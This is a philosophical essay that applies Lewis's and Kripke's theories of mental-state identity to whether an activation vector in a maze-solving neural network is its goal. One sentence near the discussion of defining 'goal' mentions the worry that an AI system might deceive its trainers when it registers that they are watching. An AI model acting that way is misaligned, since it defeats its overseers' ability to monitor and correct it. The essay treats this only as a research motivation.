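4. When a new wall blocks the route, the map state changes and the goal state doesn't, and the mouse takes another route to the same place.
5. When there are several objects in the maze, the goal state has the value for the one the mouse goes to, even if the network registers where all of them are.

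The theory needs only one term for all the possible destinations. In a footnote, Lewis points out that there are as many beliefs as propositions to believe, and suggests treating belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, as temperature relates objects to numbers. Likewise, the goal state here relates the network to places.

Suppose the candidate for the map is another vector, m. The researcher checks that g and m vary with the picture as they should. When she overwrites only g, the mouse sets off for the new place by an open route. When she overwrites only m, the mouse heads for the same place but tries to walk around walls that aren't there. When she drops a wall in front of the mouse, it goes around it and g keeps its value. When she puts a white cheese and a yellow ball in the same maze, g has the value for whichever one the mouse goes to.

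In that case T[g, m] is true. If no other pair of states satisfies T, then by the definition the goal is g and the map is m. The researcher can't accept all this and still hold that g merely accompanies or causes the goal, just as the guests can't agree about what Plum did and still wonder whether he is X.

The condition about several objects is there to distinguish the goal from a record of where the cheese is. In mazes that contain only cheese, such a record could meet all the other conditions. The method allows one state to occupy two roles, so if our theory of the mouse didn't distinguish between goals and beliefs, g might turn out to be both.

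Decodable states in real networks may meet only some of these conditions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* decoded a map from a language model, and the map gives the agent's own position. That meets part of the condition on maps, but decoding a state doesn't show that it helps to cause the next step. Before the model reasoned, its representations also carried information about longer plans, and afterwards they were more narrowly about the next action. A state may therefore occupy a role at one stage of a computation but not at another.

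Even if g met all five conditions perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether the mouse is after cheese or yellow things, because the conditions are about places, not cheese. To find the standing goal, we would have to define another role, filled by whatever lasting feature of the weights makes pictures of mazes set g to the location of the cheese, or of the yellow thing.

### What "typically" allows

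A state that typically occupies a role needn't have its usual effects every time. Cutting all of g's outgoing connections seemed to produce a mouse with g's top-left values but no aim of reaching the corner. Lewis could disagree, because he wants his theory in *Reduction of Mind* (1994) to allow for someone who is totally and incurably paralysed but has a rich mental life. If g is the state that typically sends the mouse to the corner, a mouse with those connections cut may still aim to get there, even though it can't act on that aim.

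That answer depends on what is typical, and it isn't obvious which cases count. For a person, the relevant cases might be the members of the population she belongs to. *Of Mice and Madmen* argues that this would leave what any individual believes or wants completely undetermined, because individuals could swap states without changing what is typical of the population. The paper does not offer this as a reason to reject Lewis's general approach.

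For a single network, the obvious population is its runs, but we still have to decide which runs to include. In the training mazes, the goal state has the same typical causes and effects as a record of the cheese's position. The two differ only if we also count mazes that contain a ball. A researcher who says that g typically plays the goal role should therefore specify the range of inputs.

### Near misses

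Real theories are seldom exactly right. If the detective says 11:17 when the right time is 11:37, his story is strictly true of nobody, but that doesn't show that X, Y and Z don't exist. Lewis lets the names refer to whichever people fit the story best, as long as they fit it well enough and nobody else fits it equally well. For mental states, he suggests building some tolerance into the theory itself, so that it requires most of the familiar claims about them to be true, but not all.

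So g could still be the goal if it failed one of the five conditions, for example if it fluctuated whenever a new wall appeared. But suppose an earlier layer contains a record of the cheese's position, which stays steady when walls appear but has the wrong value when the mouse goes for the ball. Then g and the record each meet four conditions. If all the conditions matter equally, neither fits them better than the other, and on Lewis's 1972 view the word "goal" names nothing in this network.

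Adding more conditions has the opposite risk. Lewis (1970) observes in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* that a stronger theory is less likely to be true of two sets of things but more likely to be true of none. A researcher should therefore decide which conditions matter most before she looks inside the network. If she decides afterwards, she can probably find a weighting that favours her candidate.

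### When two states fit

A perfect fit isn't enough if two states achieve it. Suppose the detective's story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and also of Green, White and Scarlet. Lewis held in 1972 that the story is then false and "X" names nobody. "The moon of Mars" names nothing for the same reason, since Mars has two moons. Such phrases still have a meaning, because we know what they would name if only one thing fit them.

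The philosopher Rudolf Carnap suggested a more relaxed rule, under which the new terms name the members of some realisation or other. Lewis objected that if a theory has several realisations, only an arbitrary choice could settle which one the terms name. He saw no reason why scientists shouldn't hope for theories with just one realisation.

Suppose that the mouse's network copies g into a later layer, that this copy, g′, steers the mouse, and that m affects the steps only after the copying. The picture causes g′ by way of g. The two vectors always match, and either of them, together with m, leads to the next step. So g, g′ and their combined state each meet all five conditions. By Lewis's 1972 rule, the word "goal" then names nothing in this network, which is odd because the mouse goes to the cheese just as it would have without the copy.

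By 1994 Lewis had changed his mind and thought it might be better, sometimes or always, to say that the name of a doubly occupied role is ambiguous. This is more plausible for the mouse, since the researcher who points to g and the one who points to g′ have both found something that deserves the name "goal". But g and g′ are different states, so they can't both be *the* goal in the same sense.

Another solution is to make the role more specific. We could reserve "goal" for the last state before the one that picks the step, which would favour g′. We could also look for a larger state that includes both candidates. Lewis imagines two calculators in which a switch selects the register that holds the digit to be carried. It would be a mistake, he thinks, to say that register A plays this role in one machine and register B in the other. In both of them it is played by the state of whichever register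 the switch selects. If a network used g on some inputs and a different vector on others, depending on a third activation, then a similar description might supply a single occupant. (How often real networks use several circuits for one job is an experimental question.)

Knowing that g fits the role does not rule out a second occupant. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis imagines a machine that people know only by rules of the form "in this state, that input produces this output and puts the machine into that other state". When they open the machine, they may find mechanical states that obey the rules, but only a complete account of the mechanism would show that no other states do. Nobody has such an account of a brain. A researcher can have all of a network's weights and activations, which is a great advantage, but she would still have to search an enormous number of combinations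 of activations for a second fit.

### The state and the property of having it

Suppose that a second network also heads for cheese, but that a different vector, h, plays the goal role there. Lewis thought that the same might be true of pain in humans and Martians. On his view, the goal is g in the first network and h in the second. But the networks also share the property of having the goal, and this property can't be g or h, because each network has only one of them.

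Lewis had already drawn this distinction in 1966. He held that to have an experience is to be in whatever state occupies a certain role, and he denied that this attribute is the same as the state that occupies the role. He gave the example of his blue socks. Blue was the colour of his socks, but being blue is not the same attribute as being the colour of his socks. If he had worn red ones, the sky would still have been blue, but it would no longer have been the colour of his socks.

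So an experiment can show that g is the goal state of this network without showing that having the goal is the same property as having g. The distinction also affects Nagel's formulation, which would identify the network's having the goal with its being in a certain computational state. Lewis can accept this if "having the goal" means being in the state that is in fact this network's goal, but not if it means being in whatever state plays the goal role.

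The shared property resembles D*, the endless list of computational states joined by "or". Lewis thinks the shared property is too miscellaneous to cause anything. When a piece of meat cooks because someone fried it in one suburb, we don't add that it also cooked because it was either fried there or boiled in another suburb. A goal ought to cause behaviour, so he uses "goal" for the particular state, not the shared property.

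Many philosophers use the name for the shared property instead and call g its realisation. Lewis considers this a superficial mistake, since both sides believe in the same two properties and disagree only about which one gets the name. The blog post *Lewis on multiply realizable properties* doubts his reason for rejecting this usage, and suggests that it is difficult but not impossible for the shared property to have a causal role. Whichever usage is right, an alarm for this network has to monitor g, and a claim about all systems with the goal has to be about the shared property.

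The distinction also explains how an identity can be contingent. The state g is necessarily identical with itself, but a different state might have played the goal role. If training had started from a different random seed, some other vector might have steered the mouse. Lewis compares such terms to "the number of solar planets", which names one number but could have named another. Saul Kripke denied that "pain" is a term of this kind.

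### Is there a shared definition of "goal"?

All of this depends on the claim that "goal" means the occupant of a certain role. In 1972 Lewis thought we could find the roles of mental states by collecting platitudes, which are claims about the states' causes and effects that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. This is fairly convincing for pain. Everyone knows that injury causes it, that it makes people wince, and that they want it to stop.

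Platitudes about goals are also easy to list. People with a goal tend to do what they believe will achieve it, try another way if one is blocked, and stop once they succeed. They are also disappointed when they fail, can usually say what their goals are, and sometimes give one up after thinking it over. The maze network can do the first three things but presumably none of the last three. If the definition requires most of the six, the mouse has no goal, so g isn't one. If the first three are enough, g may well be a goal, but so may a thermostat's setting, which keeps the heating on for longer when someone opens a window.

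*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a similar problem for language agents, programs that store sentences in memory and use them to decide what to do. It points out that if mental states are defined by their roles, whether these agents have beliefs and desires depends on what those roles are. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's proposal requires states that cause things and can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied, and the stored sentences seem to qualify. Another proposal considers only how a system is disposed to behave and think, and language agents can meet that too. A third, psychofunctionalism, takes the roles from scientific psychology. Its supporters may deny that language agents have beliefs and desires, because the agents are built so differently from people.

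By 1994 Lewis no longer thought that collecting platitudes was enough. He compared our understanding of the mind to our knowledge of grammar. We can recognise which explanations of behaviour fit that understanding, but we can't state its principles. This makes a shared definition more credible, since people are good at predicting one another from what they want. But it also means we can't just write down the goal role and check whether g fills it. Our judgements about people may also not extend to networks.

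Even with an agreed definition, there might be no separate state for each goal. Lewis raises this problem for belief. If beliefs are stored like sentences on a page, each one could be a separate item with its own causes and effects. But if they are stored like a map, no part of the map shows only that one suburb is east of another, because any part that shows this also shows other things. In that case, he thinks, "one belief" isn't the sort of thing that can occupy a causal role.

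Goals could be like that too. Brown and Young could predict most of their agents' choices from a single score for each object. If one internal ranking produces all of such an agent's choices, we could look for the state that plays the role of the whole ranking, but there may be no separate state that is the goal of reaching the red sphere.

Some philosophers think we can do without definitions of this kind. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that explaining something in more basic terms requires an analysis of the concept. Chalmers and Jackson (2001) reply in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* that it does. If Block and Stalnaker are right, a researcher might have good reason to identify the mouse's goal with g without first defining "goal". But the identity would no longer follow from her results in the way Lewis describes, so she would need another argument for it, such as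 Smart's appeal to simplicity.

She could also define "goal" herself, since Lewis designed his method for new words. Like the detective, she would state the role, and experiments would then determine whether g, and only g, occupies it. Goals in her sense might still not be the ones people worry about. A state that stays fixed when the route is blocked is clearly relevant to the worry that a system will find its way around any obstacle we put in front of it. But if the worry is that the system will deceive its trainers, she needs further conditions on what the state does when the system registers that they are watching.

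## Does the necessity of identity refute contingent identity?

Lewis's account allows that g can be the mouse's goal even though some other vector might have been. Saul Kripke's objection to theories of this kind starts from a short proof that nothing is contingently identical to anything. Kripke notes in *Identity and Necessity* (1971) that philosophers had stated the argument many times before, though they often found its conclusion paradoxical.

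1. Whatever is true of a thing is true of anything identical to it (Leibniz's law).
2. Everything is necessarily identical to itself, so x has the property of being necessarily identical to x.
3. Suppose that x = y.
4. By Leibniz's law, y also has the property of being necessarily identical to x.
5. So if x = y, then necessarily x = y. In symbols, ∀x∀y(x = y → □(x = y)).

One could object to step 2 that x might not have existed, in which case it would not have been identical to anything. Kripke avoids this by counting a statement as necessary if it is true in every possible case in which the things it mentions exist. He also gives a quicker argument for the necessity of identity in the preface to *Naming and Necessity* (1980). No pair of things could be a counterexample, because two different things aren't identical and a thing paired with itself is necessarily identical to itself.

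Nothing in the proof requires x and y to be physical objects, so it also works for properties. Let F be aiming at the top left corner and let G be having g's top-left values. If F = G, they are one property in every possible case, so in every possible case whatever has one has the other:

F = G → □∀x(Fx ↔ Gx)

This is the less controversial half of the modal theory. Even people who reject the other half have to agree that F and G are different if a single possible network has one without the other.

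### The inventor of bifocals

The statement "The inventor of bifocals was the first Postmaster General of the United States" is only contingently true, since Benjamin Franklin, who was both, might never have invented anything. Kripke thinks Bertrand Russell had already explained how such statements are compatible with the necessity of identity. There is a man who invented bifocals, there is a man who was the first Postmaster General, and the first man is necessarily identical to the second, because both are Franklin. It is contingent that one man did both things. The proof that identity is necessary applies to Franklin himself, and it doesn't imply that any two descriptions of him had to fit the same person.

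A rigid designator is an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible case in which it picks out anything. Kripke argues that ordinary names are rigid. If history had gone differently, the truth of "Aristotle was fond of dogs" would still depend on whether Aristotle liked dogs, but the truth of "the last great philosopher of antiquity was fond of dogs" might depend on whether someone else did. A true identity statement has to be necessary if the expressions on both sides are rigid, but it may be contingent if one of them isn't.

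The distinction applies to words for properties too. In Soames's example in *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, "blue" is rigid, but "the colour of a cloudless sky at noon" is not, because the sky might have been another colour. It is harder to say what would make a predicate like "is a cat" rigid, since different animals might have been cats. The lecture handout *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011) suggests avoiding this problem for mental states by treating "pain" in "pain is C-fibre firing" as the name of a property.

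"The state that steers the mouse" is a description like "the inventor of bifocals", and Lewis holds that words like "goal" and "pain" work in the same way. He agrees that everything is necessarily identical to itself, so the proof refutes his view only if words for mental states are rigid.

### Heat and pain

Kripke thinks that "pain" and "C-fibre firing" are both rigid. (C-fibres are a kind of nerve fibre, and philosophers use their firing as a stand-in for whatever brain state goes with pain.) If he is right, pain is C-fibre firing only if neither could exist without the other. But it seems that C-fibres could fire in a creature that felt nothing.

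This isn't yet a refutation, because scientific identities can also seem contingent when they are not. Heat is molecular motion, and Kripke holds that this is necessary, yet it seems there could have been molecular motion without heat. He explains this by noting that we pick out heat by the sensation it gives us. There could have been molecular motion that nobody felt as hot, perhaps because the planet's inhabitants had different nerves, and people mistake this possibility for molecular motion without heat.

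Kripke doesn't think the same explanation can work for pain, because pain, unlike heat, can't be distinguished from the feeling of it. If C-fibres could fire without anyone feeling pain, they could fire without there being any pain. Kripke says that to make heat, God needed only to set the molecules moving, though making creatures who would feel it as heat was a further task. After making the C-fibres fire, God would still have had to make the creature feel the firing as pain, rather than as a tickle or as nothing. If that was a further task, the firing is not identical to the pain.

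Lewis replies that "pain" is not rigid. He compares two situations. In the first, you have a severe pain that you once actually had, and some state plays the pain role in you. In the second, a different state plays that role and you are in that one, with everything else as similar as possible. Lewis thinks you couldn't tell the two situations apart without a laborious investigation. But if "pain" rigidly names the first state, you are not in pain in the second situation, and you would surely notice the difference.

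Pelman points out in *Metaphysics of Pain; Semantics of 'Pain'* that this argument assumes two states can both feel like pain and still be different kinds of state, which Kripke denies. For Kripke, anything that feels like pain is pain, so you are in pain in both situations and "pain" names the same kind of thing in both. Lewis also held, in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, that being pain and feeling painful are the same thing, so he and Kripke apply the word to exactly the same cases. Pelman seems right to conclude that we can't settle whether "pain" is rigid by asking which cases it applies to.

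Other philosophers accept that "pain" is rigid and that pain's identity with a brain state would be necessary, but deny that C-fibres could fire without pain. They say we can conceive of such a case only because nobody could discover the identity without investigation. Soames supports this reply with the example of his dog Lilly. He can conceive of her turning out not to be an animal, although she could not have existed without being one. He can do so because he needs evidence to rule it out, not because he is confusing her with a robot that looks like her. Soames thinks heat seems contingently related to molecular motion for the same reason, and that an identity theorist can say the same about pain.

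Brian Loar and David Papineau developed replies of this kind. Loar argued that when we think of our own pain as we feel it, we may be thinking of a brain state directly rather than through another of its properties. The thoughts "this pain" and "C-fibre firing" could then be about the same state even though no amount of reflection would connect them. Papineau accepts that pain and C-fibre firing still seem distinct even to people who believe they are identical, and attributes this to the unusual way we think about experiences. *The Rigidity of Pain* (2008) similarly accepts that pains and C-fibre firings appear distinct at a basic psychological level, but argues that these intuitions are inadequate. Kripke's argument therefore depends on how far we trust our sense of what is possible, and Soames seems right to call it inconclusive.

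### Do goals have anything like a feel?

Having a goal, in the thin sense that covers thermostats, need not feel like anything. So Kripke's reason for treating pain differently from heat doesn't, as it stands, apply to goals.

At first this seems to help the identity theorist. We usually pick out a goal by the behaviour it produces, much as we pick out heat by the sensation it produces. She can say that when we imagine g existing without the goal, we are really imagining g without its usual effects on behaviour. The goal would still be there, just as heat would still exist in a world with nobody to feel it.

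But it is hard to believe that a goal could lack even a tendency to have its usual effects. Being apt to guide behaviour seems as essential to a goal as hurting is to pain. If so, Kripke's argument works with the causal role in place of the feeling. If g could exist without playing that role, it could exist without being a goal, and it would have to be connected to something else to become one.

### Moving g to another network

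Suppose an engineer takes a network that sorts photographs of birds by species and adds copies of the units that hold g and of the earlier layers that compute g from a picture of a maze. She sets to zero every weight from the copied units to the rest of the bird network. When she shows the network a maze with cheese in the top left corner, the copied units take exactly the values they would take in the mouse's network. These values have no effect on anything, so the network sorts birds as it did before.

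The bird network contains the same vector, with the same values and causes, but it isn't aiming at the top left corner. The proof then implies that having g's top-left values is not the same property as aiming at that corner.

The bird network is a stronger case than the one about C-fibres. Someone who thinks that pain is necessarily C-fibre firing can say that C-fibre firing without pain is conceivable but impossible. But an engineer could build the bird network, so people can only dispute how to describe it.

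For example, a defender of the identity might say that the bird network is not in the same state, since g's effects depend on the later weights and the goal may be g together with those weights. This answers the original case, but the engineer can then copy the later layers too and disconnect their output. The defender can respond by including whatever uses that output. Each reply makes the identity harder to refute but less informative, because the supposed goal includes more and more of the network. Even if these replies succeed, a researcher who reported that a handful of activations were the goal would have been wrong.

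It is less obvious what Lewis would conclude, because his theory allows that a mouse may still aim to reach the corner after g's outgoing connections are cut. For Lewis it matters what the state typically does in the appropriate population. *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) lists his four criteria for choosing that population. It might be us, since the word is ours; a population the individual belongs to; one in which the individual isn't exceptional; or a natural kind, such as a species. Lewis's Martians, whose pain is a different physical state from ours, satisfy all but the first, which is enough for their state to count as pain.

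The mouse with the cut connections is still an exceptional member of the population of maze networks. The bird network presumably belongs with other networks that sort birds, and in those g doesn't steer anything. Only the first criterion could favour calling g a goal in the bird network, and only if we count the maze networks for which the researcher introduced the word as "us". So Lewis should say that the bird network has no such goal. The boundary between the two populations isn't clear, though. If the engineer started with the mouse's network and replaced it with bird-sorting parts one at a time, she couldn't use the four criteria to tell when it had changed populations.

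Lewis would still claim that g is the goal in the mouse's network, because he restricts his identities to kinds. He also says that the state that is pain in humans could occur in something that isn't human. Likewise, the bird network is in the state that is the goal in maze networks, but it doesn't have the goal. This is no more contradictory than saying that the man who in fact invented bifocals might have lived without inventing anything.

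Kripke's argument about sensations gives a different result when applied to this case. Kripke finds it absurd that a pain could have existed without being a pain, or without being a mental state at all. If a goal likewise could not have existed without being a goal, then g was not the goal even in the mouse's network, because the bird network shows that g can exist without being a goal.

A defender of token identity could reply that the g in the bird network is a different instance of the vector, so the mouse's aiming at the corner on step three may still be the instance of g in its own network. But the mouse's network computes g before it uses any of the later weights. If those weights had all been zero, the same instance of g would have occurred without guiding anything. So if that instance of aiming could not have existed without being an instance of aiming, it was not that instance of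 g.

Soames describes a similar case in which surgeons add "D-fibres" that counteract the effects of C-fibres, so that C-fibre firings that would have hurt are pleasant instead. If pain is whatever state plays the pain role, Soames sees no obvious reason why the firings that are in fact pains could not have existed without being pains. He also points out that a word can be rigid without naming something essential to its instances. For example, "blue" is rigid, but a blue door might have been red. Kripke needs "pain" to be rigid and also to name something essential to its instances, and the second doesn't follow from the first.

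Whether the second claim is plausible for goals depends on what we mean by "the goal". If we mean the state that steers the mouse, it is not absurd to say that this state might have steered nothing. But if, following Nagel, we mean the mouse's aiming at the corner, it is much harder to believe that this could have occurred without being a case of aiming. Lewis's claim about g therefore seems safe from Kripke's argument, while Nagel's formulation, which looked more natural for goals, is more exposed to it.

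A functionalist who identifies the goal with the role, and g only with what realises it, would say that the bird network lacks the goal and that g is not the goal in either network. On this view "goal" can be rigid, because it names the same shared property in every possible case. Pelman notes that this kind of functionalism doesn't identify mental states with physical ones, so the proof doesn't refute it.

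So all three views are consistent with the claim that the bird network isn't aiming at the corner. An alarm that went off whenever g had its top-left values would give a false warning for the bird network, whichever view is right about the mouse.

### The statue and the clay

For Lewis, the contingency lies only in what the word "goal" refers to. Allan Gibbard went further in *Contingent identity* (1975), arguing that one thing can be contingently identical to another even when we refer to both by name.

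The handout *Modal paradoxes* (2001) quotes his example. A sculptor makes a clay statue of the infant Goliath in two halves and sticks them together, creating both a statue, Goliath, and a new piece of clay, Lumpl. The next day he smashes the statue, and both cease to exist. Goliath and Lumpl are in the same place for exactly the same time. But if the sculptor had squashed the statue instead, Lumpl would have survived and Goliath would not. By Leibniz's law, they seem to be two things.

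Gibbard thinks they are one, partly because they have the same shape, weight, colour and location. In symbols, with s for the statue and c for the clay, his view is:

s = c and ◇(s exists and c exists and s ≠ c)

Here ◇ means "in some possible case". According to the summary in *Contingent Identity*, Gibbard holds that a name refers to a thing as a thing of some kind. "Goliath" refers to it as a statue and "Lumpl" as a lump. We can ask whether the statue would have survived squashing, or whether the lump would have, but Gibbard thinks it makes no sense to ask this about the thing itself, without specifying a kind. He therefore denies that "is necessarily identical to Lumpl" attributes a property. This blocks step 4 of the proof, because Leibniz's law applies only to properties.

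If we treat g and the goal the same way, the mouse's network contains one thing, which we can call a vector or a goal. It could have existed with nothing to steer when considered as a vector, but not when considered as a goal.

This view has a considerable drawback. Koslicki argues in *Almost Indiscernible Objects and The Suspect Strategy* that it would be arbitrary for Gibbard to exclude only the awkward statements about necessary identity. He excludes all statements about what a thing could or must be, and she objects that this also removes many harmless ones. "Is fragile" would no longer attribute a property, and neither would "conducts electricity" or "would make my foot swell if someone dropped it on me". Yet we expect Goliath and Lumpl to be alike in all these ways because they are identical, and Gibbard would need another explanation of why they are alike.

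This would be especially awkward for anyone who studies networks, because the most useful facts about g concern what would happen if someone overwrote it. If "would send the mouse elsewhere if overwritten" doesn't attribute a property, a researcher can't use Leibniz's law to compare g with the goal in that respect. The comparison that seemed most likely to settle whether g is the goal would no longer be evidence either way.

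Others conclude that the statue and the clay are two things made of the same matter. Baker, in *Why Constitution Is Not Identity*, uses a variation on Gibbard's example to argue that the clay constitutes the statue without being identical to it. *Against Strong Pluralism* names Kit Fine and Sydney Shoemaker among those who think that even things that coincide for their whole existence can be distinct. On this view, g would constitute the mouse's goal, and the engineer who copied g into the bird network would have copied what constitutes the goal without copying the goal itself. This is consistent with both Leibniz's law and the proof, but it means the network contains two things where the researcher found one.

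### Counterparts

Lewis had another way to make sense of contingent identity. In his counterpart theory, no ordinary thing exists in more than one possible world. "Franklin might have been a baker" means that some other world contains a baker who is Franklin's counterpart, someone who resembles him closely enough in the ways that matter. A thing can have two counterparts in the same world, as Franklin would if a world contained twins who both resembled him closely enough.

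The proof then fails at step 2. Everything is still necessarily self-identical, because each of a thing's counterparts is identical to itself. But x is necessarily identical to y if and only if, in every world, every counterpart of x is identical to every counterpart of y. If Franklin's counterparts in some world include twins, then in this sense he isn't necessarily identical to Franklin. Leibniz's law remains true, and we don't need to deny that "is fragile" attributes a property.

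A thing's counterparts can also depend on how we think of it. In *Counterparts of Persons and Their Bodies*, Lewis allows different counterpart relations for persons and bodies, so a person might be identical to her body even though she could have switched to a different body. Similarly, suppose a differently trained maze network contained one vector with values similar to those of this instance of g, and another that resembled it in what it steered. The first might be its counterpart as a vector, and the second its counterpart as a goal.

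A drawback of counterpart theory is that what might have happened to a thing depends on its resemblance to other things, and on which resemblances we have in mind. Kripke objected that a politician who wonders whether he might have won an election he lost is wondering about himself, not about someone similar. Lewis could answer that the politician himself might have won, and that this is true because he has a counterpart who won. Philosophers still dispute whether that answer is adequate, but the objection has less force for a vector than for a politician, since nobody is concerned about which activations in another possible network are really g.

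Lewis's counterparts are counterparts of particular things, but researchers who want to recognise a goal when it recurs need an identity between kinds of state. Lewis took properties to be classes of possible things, and a class's membership doesn't vary from world to world. So counterpart theory can't be used to defend the claim that aiming at the top left corner is the same property as having g's top-left values, because the bird network has only one of these properties.

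## What follows if different systems can have the same goal?

The bird network has g but not the goal. A network with the goal but without g would also count against identifying the goal with g, and philosophers have given much more weight to cases like that. If an octopus and a person can both be hungry although their brains have little in common, being hungry can't be the same as being in one particular brain state. Philosophers call it multiple realisation when relevantly different lower-level states produce the same higher-level property.

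Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, argued that anyone who identifies pain with a brain state has to show that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in the same physical-chemical state when they are in pain, and that no physically possible creature without pain could be in that state. He didn't rule this out, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with nearly the same structure. But the theory he was attacking covers every psychological state, so one counterexample would refute it, and he thought it overwhelmingly probable that hunger or something like it would be one.

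For goals, the argument runs:

1. Two systems can have the same goal while they are in relevantly different internal states.
2. If so, that goal is not identical to any one of those states.
3. Therefore, that goal is not identical to any one of those states.

The argument is valid, and merely possible cases are enough, because if two properties are identical, nothing could have one without the other. The theorists Putnam had in mind thought their identities were contingent, so they might have dismissed a creature that was only conceivable. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* points out, they also thought the identities held as a matter of natural law, so they had to take seriously any creature that the laws of nature allow.

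Suppose a researcher makes a narrower claim, that every maze network trained so far has g when it heads for the top left. An imaginary mouse can't refute this claim, but an actual network could. The first premise would then have to be that different networks *do* have the same goal in different states, not just that they could. This stronger premise matters more to an engineer, who won't attach an alarm to a merely possible network, though she may well attach one to a network that someone trains next year.

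Block and Fodor's *What Psychological States are Not* (1972) gives three reasons to believe the first premise. First, the brain can reassign its functions. After an early injury, for example, a right-handed person's language may develop in the right hemisphere. Second, unrelated species under similar pressures come to behave alike despite their different physiology, and their psychology may converge too. Third, someone could probably build a machine that has a psychological state without the brain state that accompanies it in animals. Of these cases, only the injured brain has been observed, and the machine is merely a possibility. The point about convergence also applies to training, which rewards the mouse for its moves, so any internal arrangement that produces the right moves will do.

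### Money and emergency calls

Jerry Fodor drew a wider conclusion, about whether one science can replace another. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when you mix it with something sour. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, uses this to illustrate the simplest kind of reduction. Chemists identify baking soda with NaHCO₃, sourness with H⁺ ions and the gas in the bubbles with CO₂, and the cooks' law then follows from chemistry. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gave the general pattern:

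- the higher-level law: S₁x → S₂x
- the bridge laws: S₁x ↔ P₁x and S₂x ↔ P₂x
- the lower-level law: P₁x → P₂x

Fodor doubted that there are bridge laws for most sciences. His example was Gresham's law in economics, roughly that bad money drives out good. People pay with wampum, dollar bills and cheques. Each payment is a physical event, but it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if all possible payments had something in common that mattered in physics. If economists wrote a separate law for every physical form of money, they would have no general law.

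The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example that involves goals more directly. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows he wants to call for help can predict that he'll dial another 1. A physiologist could trace how his neurons moved his finger, but people can learn the emergency number, notice an accident and dial in countless physically different ways, and her account would cover only one of them.

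If goals are like money, which can take many physical forms, a description of vectors can't replace a description of goals, even if every instance of a goal is an instance of some vector. Fodor accepted that every particular event is a physical event, but he denied that the kinds used in other sciences must therefore match physical kinds.

### From brain states to functional states

Putnam was arguing specifically against identifying pain with a physical-chemical state. He proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, which made his paper one of the founding statements of functionalism. His model was a probabilistic automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the probabilities of the possible outputs and next states for each state and input. The table fully defines the states, so a system made of neurons or transistors could be in them, and Putnam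 noted that even a soul could.

So his argument, as it stands, doesn't count against identifying the mouse's goal with g. The same computational state can occur in an octopus and a mammal, or on two different chips. If the network runs on a phone instead of in a data centre, for example, the electronics are different but the weights and activations can be the same.

The objection returns if different computations can serve the same goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam himself argued in 1988 that systems in different computational states can share a mental state, and used this to argue against functionalism. Block and Fodor had found a related problem in 1972. If you say "damn" when you stub your toe and I say "darn", our machine tables differ, so our pains are different states of the automaton. The difference also spreads to other states, because two states of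 a deterministic automaton are the same only if they lead to the same next states, and so on for each state after that. So if every state can eventually lead to every other, two automata that don't share all their states share none. Two mice that differed only in what they did in one corner of one maze could then have no goal in common.

That is far too strict, so a goal would have to be something more abstract than an entry in such a table. Block and Fodor suggested a broader class of states, which includes any state we can describe in terms of a machine's inputs, outputs and table, such as having just proved a certain theorem. They admitted that this claim, that psychological states correspond to some abstract property of the table, is much weaker than Putnam's.

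The original mouse stores its destination in g and works out a route. A second mouse contains nothing like g, but labels every open square with the number of steps from there to the cheese and always moves to a neighbouring square with a lower number. Both mice take a shortest route to the cheese, and both go round a new wall. If they have the same goal, then having that goal isn't the same property as running either algorithm.

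### Madmen and Martians

Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 with an analogy about a lottery. "There is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem inconsistent until we add "per week" to the first, "this week" to the second and "last week" to the third. In the same way, pain can be one state in people and another in molluscs. Physics has precedents for this, such as temperature. The temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, but the molecules of a solid can only vibrate in place, and a vacuum can have a temperature without containing any molecules. Physicists still regard temperature as a model case of reduction.

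In "Reduction of Mind", Lewis wrote these restricted identities as "M-in-K = P", where K is a kind of thing in which state P plays the role of M. For example, g and h might play the goal role in two kinds of maze network. Lewis stressed that these are still identities between types, because different things can be in state P, and the same thing can be in it at different times. He thought philosophers who had retreated to token identity had no need to.

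Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, stated a similar view in terms of structure. For each system that has the property M there is some type of structure T and some physical property P such that, as a matter of law:

∀x (Tx → (Mx ↔ Px))

Kim argued that anyone who designs a system with a psychology has to make something like this true. To control both when a state occurs and when it doesn't, the designer has to build in a physical condition that is necessary and sufficient for it. Kim's argument seems right for the robot aeroplane, but nobody decided which of the mouse's activations would carry its goal. Training might have left the mouse with several arrangements that each carry the goal on different inputs. Kim allowed for this by letting P be a list of alternatives.

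It is harder to say what the kinds are. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, Lewis imagined a Martian who groans and pulls away when someone pinches him, but who has no neurons. His pain is the inflation of small cavities in his feet. Lewis also imagined a madman, a human in the brain state that is pain in other humans. In the madman, moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes this state, which turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers. He has no wish for it to stop. Lewis wanted to count both as being in pain, so he could not identify pain with a human brain state, which the Martian lacks, or with a causal role, which the madman's state does not play.

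Lewis's solution was to ask what is typical in the appropriate population, which varies with the individual. For the Martian it is Martians, and for the madman it is human beings. The blog post *Lewisian Semantics for Restricted Type-Identities II* makes the same point with penguins, whose pain depends on what is normal among penguins.

Suppose a laboratory trains 100 maze networks with the same architecture (the same layout of layers and units) but different random seeds. In 70 of them, units 1 to 4 represent the destination and units 5 to 8 register walls. In the other 30, these roles are reversed. If the population includes every network with this architecture, the typical goal state is a state of units 1 to 4. The 30 networks then resemble the madman, and their goals depend on units that register walls. That can't be right, since they go to the cheese as reliably as the rest. They surely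 resemble the Martians instead, and so belong to a separate population.

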